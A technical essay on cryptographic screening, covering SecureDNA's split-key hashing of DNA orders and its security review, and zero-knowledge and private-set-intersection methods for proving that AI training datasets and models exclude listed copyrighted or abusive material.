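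Curators start with the sequences of viruses, toxins and other hazards that governments control or that scientists consider potentially dangerous. Software cuts each sequence into overlapping windows of a fixed length. With five-letter windows, GATTACAG would give GATTA, ATTAC, TTACA and TACAG. Real windows are longer, and some use the letters of the protein that the DNA encodes.

For some windows, the software also generates up to 10 million variants that differ by a few letters but would probably still work. It can then find similar sequences by searching for exact matches. This is practical for DNA because the curators only have to list variants they expect to keep working, whereas an image fingerprint has far too many similar fingerprints to list.

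Finally, the software removes every window that also occurs in a harmless sequence. If β is the set of windows from hazards, β′ the set of variants and α the set of windows from harmless sequences, the protected list is

(β ∪ β′) \ α

If TTACA also occurred in a harmless bacterium, it would come off the list, and the other three windows could still identify the hazard. Baum and colleagues found that nearly all controlled viruses have thousands of windows that occur in nothing else.

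Most of the hazards are public, but the choice of variants is not. Someone who knew which variants were on the list could design a sequence that avoided it. Governments could also use the system to screen for a new threat without publicly acknowledging it, although outsiders could not then check that the entry belonged on the list.

### From a plain hash to a split key

An ordinary hash would protect neither the orders nor the list. The shortest windows carry about 60 bits, so about 10^18 are possible. A thousand graphics cards, each computing ten billion hashes a second, could try them all in 32 hours. Someone who started with published genomes could often find a match much sooner.

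Mixing a secret key into the hash would stop outsiders from testing guesses about the data, but the DNA company and the database operator would both need the key, so each could test guesses about the other's data.

The designers therefore gave the key to a third party, a key server, which helps the company compute each keyed hash through an OPRF without seeing the order. The key server can also limit the number of windows a company submits, based on how much DNA the company could plausibly make. Guessing what is on the hidden list on a useful scale would take far more windows than that.

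If a single server held the key, a thief who broke into it could take the key, and DNA companies everywhere would have to stop work if it went offline. So the designers split the key with Shamir secret sharing, the method Apple planned to use for its vouchers. Five servers in different places hold one share each, and any three can do the calculation. Screening continues if two servers fail, and two stolen shares reveal nothing about the key.

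The key also changes every one to two weeks, so the servers have to hash the entire list again each time. They can do this in three days if necessary. To steal a working key, an attacker would have to control three servers at once between two changes.

### One order, step by step

When a customer orders a sequence, the screening has six steps:

1. The company's software cuts the order into overlapping windows, reading it in both directions, and translates it into protein fragments.
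2. It hashes each window to a number and raises the number to a random power, which hides it.
3. It sends the blinded numbers to the key servers. Each server raises them to the power of its own share and returns the results.
4. The software combines the answers from three servers and removes the random power. It now has the keyed hash of each window.
5. It sends the keyed hashes to the database, which looks them up in its table of hashed hazards.
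6. The database returns a signed answer: accept the order, accept it with an alert, or deny it.

The combining in step 4 works without anyone reassembling the key, as the earlier example modulo 23 shows. Suppose the key is again 5, but now any two of three servers can use it together. Their shares are points on a line that equals 5 at x = 0. The powers of the numbers in this example repeat every 11 steps, so only the shares' remainders modulo 11 matter. The line 5 + 4x, taken at x = 1, 2 and 3, gives the three servers the shares 9, 2 and 6.

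The company blinds its item 3 as 4, as before. The first server returns 4^9, which is 13, and the second returns 4^2, which is 16. The company squares the first answer and divides by the second:

13² / 16 = 12 modulo 23

(Dividing here means finding the number that gives 13² when multiplied by 16, again modulo 23.) A single server with the whole key, 5, would also have returned 12, because twice the first share minus the second is 2 × 9 − 2 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11. The company unblinds 12 as before and gets 13, the keyed hash of its item.

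A corrupt key server could return a wrong number, giving a hazard a hash that isn't on the list. Key servers could prove each answer correct, but this would add a lot of computation. *Efficient Maliciously Secure Oblivious Exponentiations*, by Baum, Berlips and colleagues, describes a check that needs less computation, and SecureDNA uses it. The company screening the order adds an extra item to each batch, chosen so that the company knows what the product of all the results should be.

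In the example, the system publishes the number 2 and its masked form, 2^5 = 9 modulo 23. The company raises both to a random power, say 3, and gets 8 and 16, so it knows that the key turns 8 into 16. If its real items are 2 and 3, it adds the item 9, because 2 × 3 × 9 = 8 modulo 23. It blinds all three separately and sends them. The correct results are 9, 13 and 8, and their product is 16, as expected. If a corrupt server changed the 13 to 12, the product would be 13, and the company would detect the error. A server can't make its errors cancel out, because it doesn't have the random powers.

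The check added less than 5% to the computation in every test. If it detects a wrong answer, the company can work out which server gave it without contacting the servers again. The check protects an honest company from dishonest servers, but it doesn't stop the company itself from cheating.

### What the database learns and signs

The database's operator holds a table of keyed hashes that it can't read. If an order contains no hazards, the operator learns only the order's length and possibly whether it shares windows with other orders, since equal windows have equal hashes until the key changes. If part of the order matches, the operator learns which entries matched but nothing about the rest of the order.

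The database also logs which listed windows each company has ordered. This log can reveal when several companies have each made a piece of the same hazard, which none of them could detect alone. It records the company but not the customer.

The company can keep the signed answer as evidence that it screened the order. The answer includes the time of the check, the number of windows the company submitted and the version of the list the database used. The version matters because an order that passed in January might fail in March if the curators had added a hazard in between. A company accused of making something dangerous could show that it had checked against the list in force at the time.

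Some laboratories need hazardous DNA, for example to develop vaccines. A biosafety officer can sign an exemption that lists the sequences a laboratory may order. A researcher submits the exemption with proof of identity, such as a one-time code. The database then logs any matches to the listed sequences but does not deny the order because of them.

### Speed and false alarms

Baum and colleagues report that the company's software processes about 1,100 letters of DNA a second on one processor thread, or twice that on a core that runs two threads. A key server with four threads processes 4,400 letters a second. The database processes 41,500 letters a second per disk in the cloud and over 74,000 on a faster physical machine. The company's software and the key servers are slower because they do the elliptic-curve arithmetic, while the database only looks up values. A list 15 times as long would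 not slow the lookups.

In one demonstration, a client screened 40 million letters in under ten minutes for 61 cents of cloud computing. Baum and colleagues calculate that the current servers could screen more than four trillion letters a year, enough for the world's projected orders until 2029.

They also screened more than 67 million letters from over 150,000 real orders, which companies in the United States, Europe and China had anonymised. Most were for biological research, but about 6 million letters were for storing digital data in DNA. The system found no match for 96% of the sequences. It flagged 0.57% without recommending refusal, mostly because they came from unregulated viruses that infect people, which several companies had asked to be alerted about. It would have denied another 0.27%.

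Thirty of the denials were mistakes. That is one in 5,000 orders and about 7% of all denials, a far smaller share than in Amazon's reports. All 30 came from relatives of controlled viruses or from mutants that researchers had made on purpose, not from random coincidences. None of these sequences were in GenBank, the public database that the curators use to identify harmless windows.

The system raised no false alarms on sequences that were in GenBank. This result is less impressive because the curators had already removed every window that also occurs in an unregulated GenBank sequence. The 30 mistakes are therefore the better measure of how the system handles new sequences. At current volumes, Baum and colleagues expect about four such mistakes a day worldwide, compared with around 50 requests a day from laboratories that need a controlled sequence.

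They also report that the system missed none of the controlled sequences in the sample. But the sample was ordinary customer orders, so the test can't measure how well the system would catch someone trying to disguise a hazard.

### An outside security review

*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) examines how the designers implemented the cryptography in software. Most of the team are at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one also works for the NSA. They presented the results at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2026. The published descriptions left out much of the detail, so the team worked out the protocols partly from version 1.0.8 of the source code, about 64,000 lines. They then used a program that searches for every essentially different way a protocol can run when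 an attacker controls the network.

In every case the program found, the cryptography remained unbroken and the blinding protected customers' orders. The blinding would protect them even if the internet connection's ordinary encryption failed.

They found a problem in how the machines identify themselves. A DNA company's software could verify which key server or database server it had reached, but the server could not be sure who was connecting. The company proved its identity by signing a message that did not state which server it was for, so a corrupt server could pass the signed message to an honest server and pose as the company. Gavin Lowe had found a similar flaw in 1995 in a well-known protocol from 1978.

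This mattered because the query limits depend on knowing who is asking. A corrupt server could use up many companies' allowances to test guesses about the protected list, and the honest servers would attribute the queries to those companies. Sherman and colleagues built a working demonstration.

They still rate the risk as low. An attacker would first have to take over a server or get companies to connect to a false one, and someone in that position could do damage in simpler ways, such as returning wrong answers. Version 1.1.0 fixed the flaw with about five lines of code that add both parties' identities and a value unique to the connection to the signed message. The same program found no attack on the new version.

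A second weakness was that the database's answers were not tied to specific queries. In principle, an attacker could have replaced the answer to one order with the answer to another, but only if the software resumed an old connection, which it does not allow. Version 1.1.0 also has an optional mode in which the database signs a hash of the query together with its answer. This would prevent swapping if the developers have implemented it properly, which Sherman and colleagues had not checked. It also makes the signed record more useful, because the company can show which order it refers to.

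### How much the list's secrecy matters

When Sherman and colleagues described the attack to the SecureDNA team, the team replied that keeping the list secret was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. The exceptions were the few newly discovered hazards that are not yet widely known. Sherman and colleagues had the impression that the team cared most about getting companies to adopt the system, and therefore about the privacy of orders. An earlier project document had called for the list's secrecy to be "protected at the highest possible level while preserving usability".

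The team is right about hazards that anyone can look up. But if the whole list were public, a DNA company could download it and check orders on its own computers, without sending them anywhere or relying on key servers. Sherman and colleagues similarly say that much simpler designs would be possible without a secret list. The new hazards and the variants justify the complicated design, and the query limits are meant to keep them secret.

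The team can also protect the variants by choosing new ones each time it rebuilds the list. Whatever an attacker has learned about the old ones then loses most of its value. This doesn't protect a newly discovered hazard, which has to stay on the list.

For everything else the team relies mainly on monitoring. It told Sherman and colleagues that unpublished software looks for unusual behaviour and that staff can then revoke a company's access. The published code had let companies set their own query limits, but the team said the servers now enforce limits too. Sherman and colleagues prefer stronger protocols, because monitoring is expensive and hard for organisations to sustain for years.

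They also found differences between the design and the running system. The design calls for the servers to create the key together so that nobody ever has all of it, but in practice one party generated the key and then split it. The team said a future update would change this. The team also doubted that any quantum-resistant replacement for the OPRF would be fast enough.

### What carries over to AI training data

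Developers of biological models could use this design with few changes, cutting the genomes in their training data into the same windows and sending them through the same kind of key servers. The difficulty would be the query limit. A DNA company has no reason to submit more than it can make, so unusually many queries are suspicious. But a training set may contain trillions of letters, and a developer checking all of them would look much like someone trying to extract the list. The list holder would have to vet developers or run the check on premises it controls.

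Because equal windows have equal hashes, the database's operator could also tell how much two developers' datasets overlap, even if none of the shared windows are on the list. Developers may want to hide this. Sending them the masked list, as in the earlier OPRF design, avoids the problem but makes a stolen key more dangerous, whereas a thief who has SecureDNA's key still needs the table.

Much of the method would work for copied text. A publisher could cut an unpublished novel into windows of 13 tokens, and a developer could not reconstruct the book one token at a time without the key servers' help. The publisher could also remove windows that occur elsewhere, as SecureDNA's curators do, which would take out copyright notices and stock phrases. For a famous book, this would remove too much, because people quote its best-known passages all over the web. Exemptions might also work, with a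 developer presenting a signed licence for some of the books to have those matches ignored.

Text differs from DNA most in how freely it can be reworded. A variant of a hazardous sequence has to keep working in a living cell, which limits how much it can change, while a paraphrase only has to keep the original meaning. If each word in a 20-word sentence has two possible synonyms, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, ways to write the sentence without changing the word order. No list holder could add them all for every sentence of a book. DNA screening may eventually have a similar problem, since Baum and colleagues expect tools for designing new proteins to gradually make it less effective.

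The design also assumes that the DNA company wants to comply. Baum and colleagues say that software alone can't stop a company from making whatever it likes. They expect the law and the risk of being sued to make companies run the check properly. For benchtop machines, they suggest tamper-resistant hardware that won't start printing until it receives a valid answer.

Many DNA companies do not appear to screen orders. Members of an industry consortium screen voluntarily and account for about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, according to an estimate cited by Baum and colleagues. But *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Zakaria and colleagues attribute this more to governments not yet having considered the matter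 than to opposition.

An AI developer that wants abuse images out of its data is in much the same position as a DNA company willing to screen its orders. But a developer that expects a copyright claim has a reason to evade the check. It could submit a cleaned copy of its dataset, receive a genuine signed record that nothing matched, and train its model on the original.

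## Proving that a committed dataset contains no listed item

*Faster Secure Comparisons with Offline Phase for Efficient Private Set Intersection* (2022) points out that even a private set intersection (PSI) protocol that protects against malicious parties can't stop a developer from entering a cleaned copy of its dataset. The developer therefore has to commit to its dataset before the check, so that every later answer is about the same files. It can then prove that particular items are absent, which is fairly easy if it may see the items and much harder if it may not.

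### Fixing a dataset with one hash

The simplest commitment is a hash of the whole dataset. If the developer publishes the hash before training, anyone who later gets the dataset can hash it again and see whether it has changed. But this check requires the whole dataset. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets the developer reveal one item at a time and prove that it was in the committed dataset.

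Suppose a dataset has eight files with the two-digit fingerprints 04, 19, 33, 58, 71, 86, 90 and 97. The developer hashes each fingerprint, which gives the eight leaves of the tree. It then hashes the leaves in pairs to get four hashes, those four in pairs to get two, and those two together to get one. This last hash, the root, is the commitment. With SHA-256 it is 32 bytes long, however large the dataset.

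To show that 58 is in the dataset, the developer reveals 58 and three hashes: the leaf for 33, the hash of the pair 04 and 19, and the hash of the right half of the tree. Anyone can combine these and check that they get the published root. To fake this proof for a file that isn't in the dataset, the developer would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for SHA-256.

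Doubling the dataset adds one hash to each path. A tree with 5.5 billion leaves needs paths of 33 hashes, or about 1 kB, because paths of 32 hashes can cover only 2^32 (4.3 billion) leaves.

Someone could use the hashes along a path to test guesses about the neighbouring files. The developer can prevent this by adding a random number, called a salt, to each fingerprint before hashing it, and revealing the salt only when opening that leaf.

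### Proving that an item is missing

If the leaves are in no particular order, the developer can prove that an item is absent only by opening all of them. If the leaves are sorted, the developer can show that 62 is absent by opening only 58 and 71. Their paths show that 58 is the last leaf in the left half of the tree and 71 is the first in the right half, so there is no leaf between them that could hold 62.

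This works only if the whole tree is sorted. A dishonest developer could arrange the leaves as 04, 19, 33, 58, 71, 86, 90, 62. Because 58 and 71 would still be neighbours, verifiers would accept a proof that 62 is absent, even though it is the last leaf. The developer must therefore also prove, once for each tree, that every leaf is larger than the one before it.

For the IWF's 3.2 million fingerprints, the paths would take up less than 7 GB, which is manageable. The leak is a bigger problem, because each answer reveals two of the developer's fingerprints. A check of the whole list could reveal up to 6.4 million, or about 0.1% of the dataset, and anyone who received them could look for files they recognised.

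Someone who can choose the questions could learn much more. After seeing 58 and 71, they could ask about 72 and learn that the next fingerprint is 86, then ask about 87 and get 90, and so on through the entire dataset. Even a few answers reveal roughly how many files the dataset has, because hashes are spread evenly and a larger dataset leaves smaller gaps between them.

A zero-knowledge set avoids these leaks. *zkSBOM* (2026) describes how these sets work and uses them to share information about software components. The owner publishes a short commitment to a set and can then prove whether any given item is in it, without revealing anything else, even the set's size. With a sorted hash tree, the developer would prove that it knows two neighbouring leaves, one below 62 and one above, without showing which leaves they are.

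### How a zero-knowledge proof is built

The developer must first turn its claim into constraints, which are simple rules that a set of numbers must satisfy. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a common design in which the numbers fill a grid. A constraint can require two cells to be equal, the cells in a row to satisfy an equation, or certain cells to match an entry in a fixed table.

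For the claim about 62, let x be the lower neighbour and y the upper one. One constraint requires 62 − x and y − 62 to appear in a table of the numbers from 1 to 99. With x = 58 and y = 71, the differences are 4 and 9, which are both in the table. If the developer tried x = 65, the difference would be −3. The arithmetic is modulo a very large prime p, so −3 becomes p − 3, which is too big for the table. Further constraints repeat the hashing along both paths, require the results to equal the published root, and require the two positions to be next to each other.

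The numbers that satisfy the constraints are called the witness. Here, the witness consists of 58, 71, their salts and the hashes on their paths. The developer could convince anyone by revealing the witness, but it wants to keep it secret.

It therefore encodes the grid as polynomials and commits to them. The constraints become an equation between polynomials, whose two sides are equal everywhere if every row of the grid obeys the rules. If any row breaks a rule, the two sides are different polynomials, which can agree at no more than a million points if their degree is one million. The prime p allows more than 10^75 points, so comparing the two sides at one random point is practically certain to expose a false claim.

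The software computes the point by hashing the commitments the developer has already made, so the developer can't pick a convenient one. Random numbers mixed into the polynomials keep their values at that point from revealing the witness.

Checking such a proof takes very little time. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested a more complicated claim, about training on one image, and a proof of about 9 kB took ten milliseconds to check. Producing the proof took longer because every step of the calculation has to go into the grid. It took between 47 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the precision of the arithmetic.

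This version also needs a set of public numbers derived from a secret that nobody may know, since anyone who knew it could forge proofs. More than 75 participants jointly generated the numbers, which are safe to use if at least one participant was honest. An alternative avoids this set-up but produces larger proofs.

### The first copyright audit

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used these proofs to build ZkAudit, apparently the first system to run this kind of copyright audit on a committed training set. The developer publishes commitments to its data and to the finished model's weights, along with a proof that training on the data produced the weights. Someone who wants an audit then proposes a calculation on the data, the weights or both. The developer runs it and publishes the output with a proof that the calculation used the committed versions.

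The calculation could be almost anything, including one that simply prints the training data, so the developer has to agree to it first. For the copyright audit, the proof covers three operations on each training image:

1. Check that the image is part of the committed dataset.
2. Run it through a neural network to get its features, a list of numbers similar to an embedding.
3. Compare these with the features of the rightsholder's image and confirm that they are different enough.

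The researchers tried this on flowers-102, a collection with 1,020 training photographs of 102 kinds of flowers. The audit cost $108, or about ten cents an image. They based their costs on a cloud machine that rented for $1.286 an hour, so the audit took about 84 machine-hours, or five minutes per image.

Most of this time presumably went into proving the neural network's calculations, because comparing two lists of numbers takes far less work. If so, a developer could save money by committing to the features and reusing them for the next rightsholder, though Waiwitlikhit and colleagues did not test this.

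Unlike PSI, the audit stops the developer from substituting a cleaned dataset after seeing a rightsholder's request, and it lets anyone check the result later. Comparing features can also catch resized or recompressed copies.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues report the cost of the audit but no test of whether the features distinguish a copy from another photograph of the same flower, so it is unknown how many copies the audit would catch. False matches are also a problem. If even one image that isn't a copy falls within the limit, the developer can't prove that every image is different. The audit would then have to return a count of matches, or the developer would have to show somebody the disputed pictures.

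ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, though not its weights. It reveals the number of training items too, because the developer publishes a commitment for each one. The audit assumes that the committed images are the real ones. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that a complete audit would need separate proofs that the input data are valid and that the developer converted them properly into the model's format.

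Later work has mostly kept that assumption. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) says that existing work on proofs of training assumes an authentic dataset, and makes the same assumption. It explicitly excludes companies that forge or freely choose the dataset they commit to.

### Recording sources and licences

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) puts more information into the hash tree. Each leaf is a hash of a training example together with its source, its licence and a record of how the developer processed it. Without revealing which examples it used, the developer can prove that each batch of training examples came from the tree and that the examples stayed within agreed quotas, such as a quota for each language. If the quota for unlicensed works were zero, this would amount to a proof that training used none. *ZKPROV* (2025) also uses zero-knowledge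 proofs to show where language models' training data came from.

This could take much less computation than comparing every example with every protected work, and it doesn't require a list of protected works. But the developer writes the labels, so a pirated novel labeled "public domain" would pass. Allen and colleagues describe tools called oracles, which can prove that a program fetched a piece of data from a particular website. An oracle could therefore confirm that a site had listed the novel as public domain, but not that the listing was correct.

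### When the developer may not see the list

In ZkAudit's copyright audit, the developer needs the features of the rightsholder's image, but a hotline can't hand over its fingerprints. The party producing a zero-knowledge proof must know every number in the calculation, so a developer that isn't allowed to know 62 is on the list can't prove on its own that 62 is missing from the dataset.

The two sides therefore have to do the comparison together, as in PSI, while the developer proves that it is using its committed set. In *PICS*, Goel, Miao and colleagues show that the developer needs to prove only that one message is consistent with its commitment. Each party could in principle attach a zero-knowledge proof to every message it sends, but the paper rejects this as impractical because the proofs would have to cover all of the protocol's own cryptography.

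The starting point is the vector-OLE protocol described earlier, in which the dataset holder has u and w, the list holder has v and Δ, and w = uΔ + v. The dataset holder sends its encoded set P as u + P. PICS also requires the dataset holder to publish a 32-byte commitment to P before sending this.

After receiving u + P, the list holder treats all these lists as polynomials and picks a random point. The dataset holder has to reveal the values of P and w at that point, and prove that the value of P fits the commitment. The list holder then checks that

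u + P = (w − v) / Δ + P

where it already has the left side from the earlier message.

For example, working modulo 23, suppose that at the chosen point u is 3, v is 4 and Δ is 5, so w is 3 × 5 + 4 = 19. If P is 7, the earlier message gives 3 + 7 = 10. The dataset holder reveals 7 and 19. The list holder computes (19 − 4) / 5 + 7 = 10 and accepts because the two results match.

Suppose the dataset holder had used a cleaned set whose encoding is 9 at this point, so that its message gives 3 + 9 = 12. Its commitment still forces it to reveal 7. To make the equation work, it would have to add 2Δ to w to hide the difference of 2, sending 19 + 10 = 29, which is 6 modulo 23. But it doesn't know Δ. It might guess Δ correctly with numbers this small, but the real protocol uses numbers of about 252 bits.

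The list holder also commits to its list, using a hash tree with salted leaves. For each match, the developer can recover the salt and check that the item was in the committed list. This would stop a hotline from adding the fingerprint of a political cartoon for just one developer. Goel and colleagues were partly responding to the fear that Apple could have used different lists for different people.

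### Who has to use the whole set

In PICS, the party that learns the matches must use exactly the set it committed to. The other party can't add items but can leave some out. Goel and colleagues describe preventing these omissions as an open problem.

For training data, the developer has to be the party that learns the matches. If the hotline learned them, the developer could leave out its worst files even though it had committed to them. When the developer learns them, PICS assures the hotline that the comparison covered the whole committed set, but the hotline still has to trust the developer's report of the matches. The developer could in principle add a zero-knowledge proof of the result, but PICS doesn't include one.

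The commitments add moderate overhead. With 16.8 million items on each side and 32 processor cores, PICS took 308 seconds on a fast local network and sent 2 GB. The same protocol without commitments took 196 seconds and sent half as much data. At 5 Mbit/s, PICS took about an hour.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) have a faster protocol for cases where only the party that learns the matches needs to commit. For a million items on each side, Goel and colleagues estimate that it takes 3.6 seconds and sends 40 MB, compared with 30 seconds and 144 MB for PICS. But its commitment is about 22 MB, compared with 32 bytes for PICS. The protocol might suit a developer and a hotline if nobody is worried about changes to the list.

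A developer can use one commitment for checks with a hotline, a publisher and a government, and all three will know that they checked the same dataset. Every value the developer reveals leaks a little information about P, so it must choose the maximum number of checks beforehand and mix in enough random numbers to compensate. It can later replace the commitment if it proves that the new one contains the same set.

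Goel and colleagues suggest using PICS for the California Delete Act, which sets up a central platform where people can ask all registered data brokers to delete their information. A broker needs to find the people in its database who have asked, but shouldn't learn who else has asked. As with AI training data, the list is secret and many parties hold datasets. They estimate that each side could commit to a set of 40 million people, about the population of California, in less than five minutes.

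### Letting a judge inspect part of a set

A commitment fixes a set but doesn't show that its contents are legitimate. In authorised private set intersection (PSI), a trusted judge inspects one party's items and signs those it approves, and only signed items can produce a match. Bartusek, Garg and colleagues (2025) call their version PSI on authenticated inputs and suggest it for uses including content moderation in encrypted messaging.

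The judge normally has to see the entire set, which defeats much of the purpose of a private check. Falzon and Markatou, in *Re-visiting Authorized Private Set Intersection*, propose showing the judge only part of it. If a hotline used their scheme for its list, it would work as follows:

1. The hotline masks every item by raising its hash to a secret power, and sends the masked items to the judge.
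2. The judge picks some of them at random.
3. The hotline reveals those items and proves that they match the masked ones.
4. If the judge approves of them, it signs all the masked items, including those it has not seen.
5. The hotline and the developer run a PSI protocol in which only signed items can match.

The judge picks the sample, so the hotline can't choose only items that it knows will pass. If the list has n items, k of them don't belong there, and the judge inspects m, the chance of finding at least one bad item is

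1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. If the judge inspects 10% of a long list, the chance is 10% for one bad item, about 65% for ten and more than 99% for fifty.

Inspecting 10% of the IWF's list would mean looking at over 320,000 abuse images, which nobody should do without a very good reason. If 1% of the entries were something else, a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include at least one of them. But if someone had added a single political cartoon to the list, the sample would have only about a 1 in 3,200 chance of including it. Sampling is therefore a good way to test whether a hotline is generally careful, but it is unlikely to catch one deliberate addition.

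Falzon and Markatou's scheme also assumes that the hotline follows the protocol, except that it may add items, and that the judge and the developer don't collude. In *Bandwidth Efficient Partial Authorized PSI*, Koster, Falzon and Markatou (2025) reduce the data sent by a factor of about 21 for sets of a million items. They also calculate how large the payouts for detected cheating must be to make honesty the best strategy. For example, suppose a party would gain $1 million from cheating and has a 10% chance of being caught before it gains anything. The penalty would then have to be more than $9 million.

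The scheme is less useful for training data because a developer wants to leave items out, not add them. A judge who inspects a sample of the committed dataset can't see what is missing, and the developer may enter only some of its signed items. Comparing the size of the set with that of the original dataset wouldn't help much either, because the developer could replace the missing files with random entries.

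To find omissions, the judge would have to sample from outside the committed set. For example, it could pick files at random from the developer's storage or download records and ask the developer for each file's path in the hash tree. If the developer had left out one file in a thousand, a sample of 5,000 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of the missing files. The judge would need access to the developer's systems, though, and could still miss a collection of pirated books on an undisclosed disk.

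### What "no listed item" means

Even a flawless proof of absence covers only the fingerprints that the developer and the list holder compared. *zkSBOM* describes a related limit of zero-knowledge sets, which can test for an item only in the form the owner committed to.

If LAION had deleted from LAION-5B only the links that matched the two hotlines' lists, it could have proved that the dataset contained nothing on either list. But nearly half of the links it eventually removed would still have been in the dataset.

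A developer that wanted to cheat, as LAION did not, could save every image again at a slightly different quality before committing to the dataset. This would change every cryptographic hash, but a model trained on the images would learn almost the same things. Similarly, changing every thirteenth token in a book would defeat a check that uses 13-token sequences.

Perceptual hashes make it harder to evade the check by altering a file, but they are hard to use in the proofs. In PICS, the developer commits to fingerprints it has already computed, so it could commit to made-up ones. To rule this out, it would have to commit to the files themselves and prove that it computed each fingerprint correctly. It would then have to show that no fingerprint is close to one on the list. Comparing 5.5 billion images with 3.2 million listed hashes would take about 18 quadrillion checks, far too many to include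 in a proof. If the list is also secret, the parties would need fuzzy PSI on committed sets, which PICS does not provide.

A developer's certificate should therefore make only a narrow claim that the developer might be able to prove, such as "No file in the dataset we committed to in March has an MD5 hash on the April version of the list." It should not say that the dataset contains no child abuse images, because the developer can't prove that.

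For text, a test of the finished model may be harder to evade with small edits, because a model trained on a slightly altered novel should still predict the original unusually well. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets an auditor choose passages after the developer has committed to a model, and the developer then proves how well the model predicts them. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) uses a model's token probabilities to test for evidence that a developer did *not* train on a dataset. This requires a separate test because failing to detect training on the dataset is not evidence that none took place. The test worked on all the datasets and models in the study, but it gives statistical evidence about a whole dataset, so it can't establish that one particular photograph or page was left out.

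## Proving that a model was trained on that dataset and nothing else

Proving that a committed dataset is clean does not show that the developer trained its model on that dataset. The commitment is a hash of some files, and the model is a long list of numbers, called weights. Neither shows whether the weights came from those files. A developer that did train on the clean files could also train the model for a few more hours on pirated books.

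Evidence about training has to show that the weights came from the committed data and no other data. A developer can either prove every step of the calculation, which takes a great deal of computation, or keep a training log and have an auditor check parts of it. Outsiders who get neither can only look for traces of the data in the model's behaviour.

### Proving every step

Training is a long series of small corrections. Suppose a model has a single weight, w = 0.5, and predicts y by multiplying x by w. A training example says that y should be 3 when x is 2, but the model predicts 1. Gradient descent, the usual training method, works out how quickly the error changes as w changes (here −4), multiplies this by a small learning rate such as 0.01, and subtracts the result:

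0.5 − 0.01 × (−4) = 0.54

In ZkAudit, the system behind the copyright audit described earlier, the developer uses public random numbers to set the order of the committed examples. For each batch, the developer then proves that it calculated the prediction, the −4 and the new weight correctly. Each proof has to start from the weights that the previous one ended with. If the developer trained on an undeclared example between two steps, the 0.54 would change, and the next proof would no longer match the previous one.

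A developer could start from a model that it had already trained on forbidden data, so ZkAudit requires training to start from random weights or a public model.

The proofs use whole numbers, so the software has to round, and crude rounding can reduce corrections this small to zero. Each extra binary digit of precision nearly doubled the time Waiwitlikhit and colleagues needed for a proof. At the 47 to 328 seconds per image mentioned earlier, proving one pass over 1,020 images would take between 13 hours and four days.

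*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that also proves at each step that the previous proof was valid, so the last proof covers the whole run. That proof is 1.36 MB and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however long the training lasted. Producing it is slow. For VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, proving each step on 16 images took 22 minutes in the preprint and roughly 15 in the published version.

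These times depend heavily on the design. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per update for a network of about the same size. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) proves that the finished model is close to the best one for the committed data, instead of proving every training step. This works well for simple models with a single best solution, which large neural networks don't have.

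### Proofs for language models

So far, proofs of training steps for large language models cover only fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model with a little more data. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a common shortcut that freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones. The table compares its times with those of other systems, including an early one from *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023). The systems used different hardware and security levels, so only large gaps in the times are meaningful.

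| System | Model | One proof covers | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | the whole training run | about an hour of preparation, then under 10 minutes |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million | a step on one image | 47.5 to 328 s |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11, 10 million | a step on 16 images | about 15 minutes |
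| Liao and colleagues | language models, 3 to 13 billion, mostly frozen | a step on one text sample | 122 to 249 s, plus 156 to 554 s for commitments |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | language model, size not reported | a step at 2,048 tokens | 16.8 to 31.2 s |

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a fine-tuning step of this kind takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. AI chips get their speed from 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The intermediate results for one step of a 7-billion-parameter model total about 2.9 terabytes. They fit on an 80 GB processor only because the software handles one layer at a time.

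Proving 1,000 such steps would take between one and a half and three days, not counting the commitments. That might be acceptable for a hospital that wants to show which records it used to adapt a model. But the proof starts from the frozen model and doesn't cover the data used to train it. Even a valid proof of fine-tuning on clean data would not show whether the original developer had trained on abuse images.

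Developers may also object to revealing their training procedure, which is often a trade secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs do not hide it, because anyone checking a proof has to know which calculation it covers.

### Proving how the finished model behaves

*zkLLMPoT* tests a committed model on text that an auditor picks, and its proof doesn't cover the training steps. The developer proves the model's loss on that text, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token. The average loss is 0.69 if the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, and 1.39 if it gives each a probability of one quarter. The auditor must choose the text after the developer commits to the model, because otherwise the developer could train the model to do well on that text.

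The developer proves only one pass through the model, so the proving time doesn't depend on the length of the training run. For 512 tokens, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, but the developer has to do this only once. These times are sums of separate measurements on synthetic inputs and include only the operations that the prototype covers.

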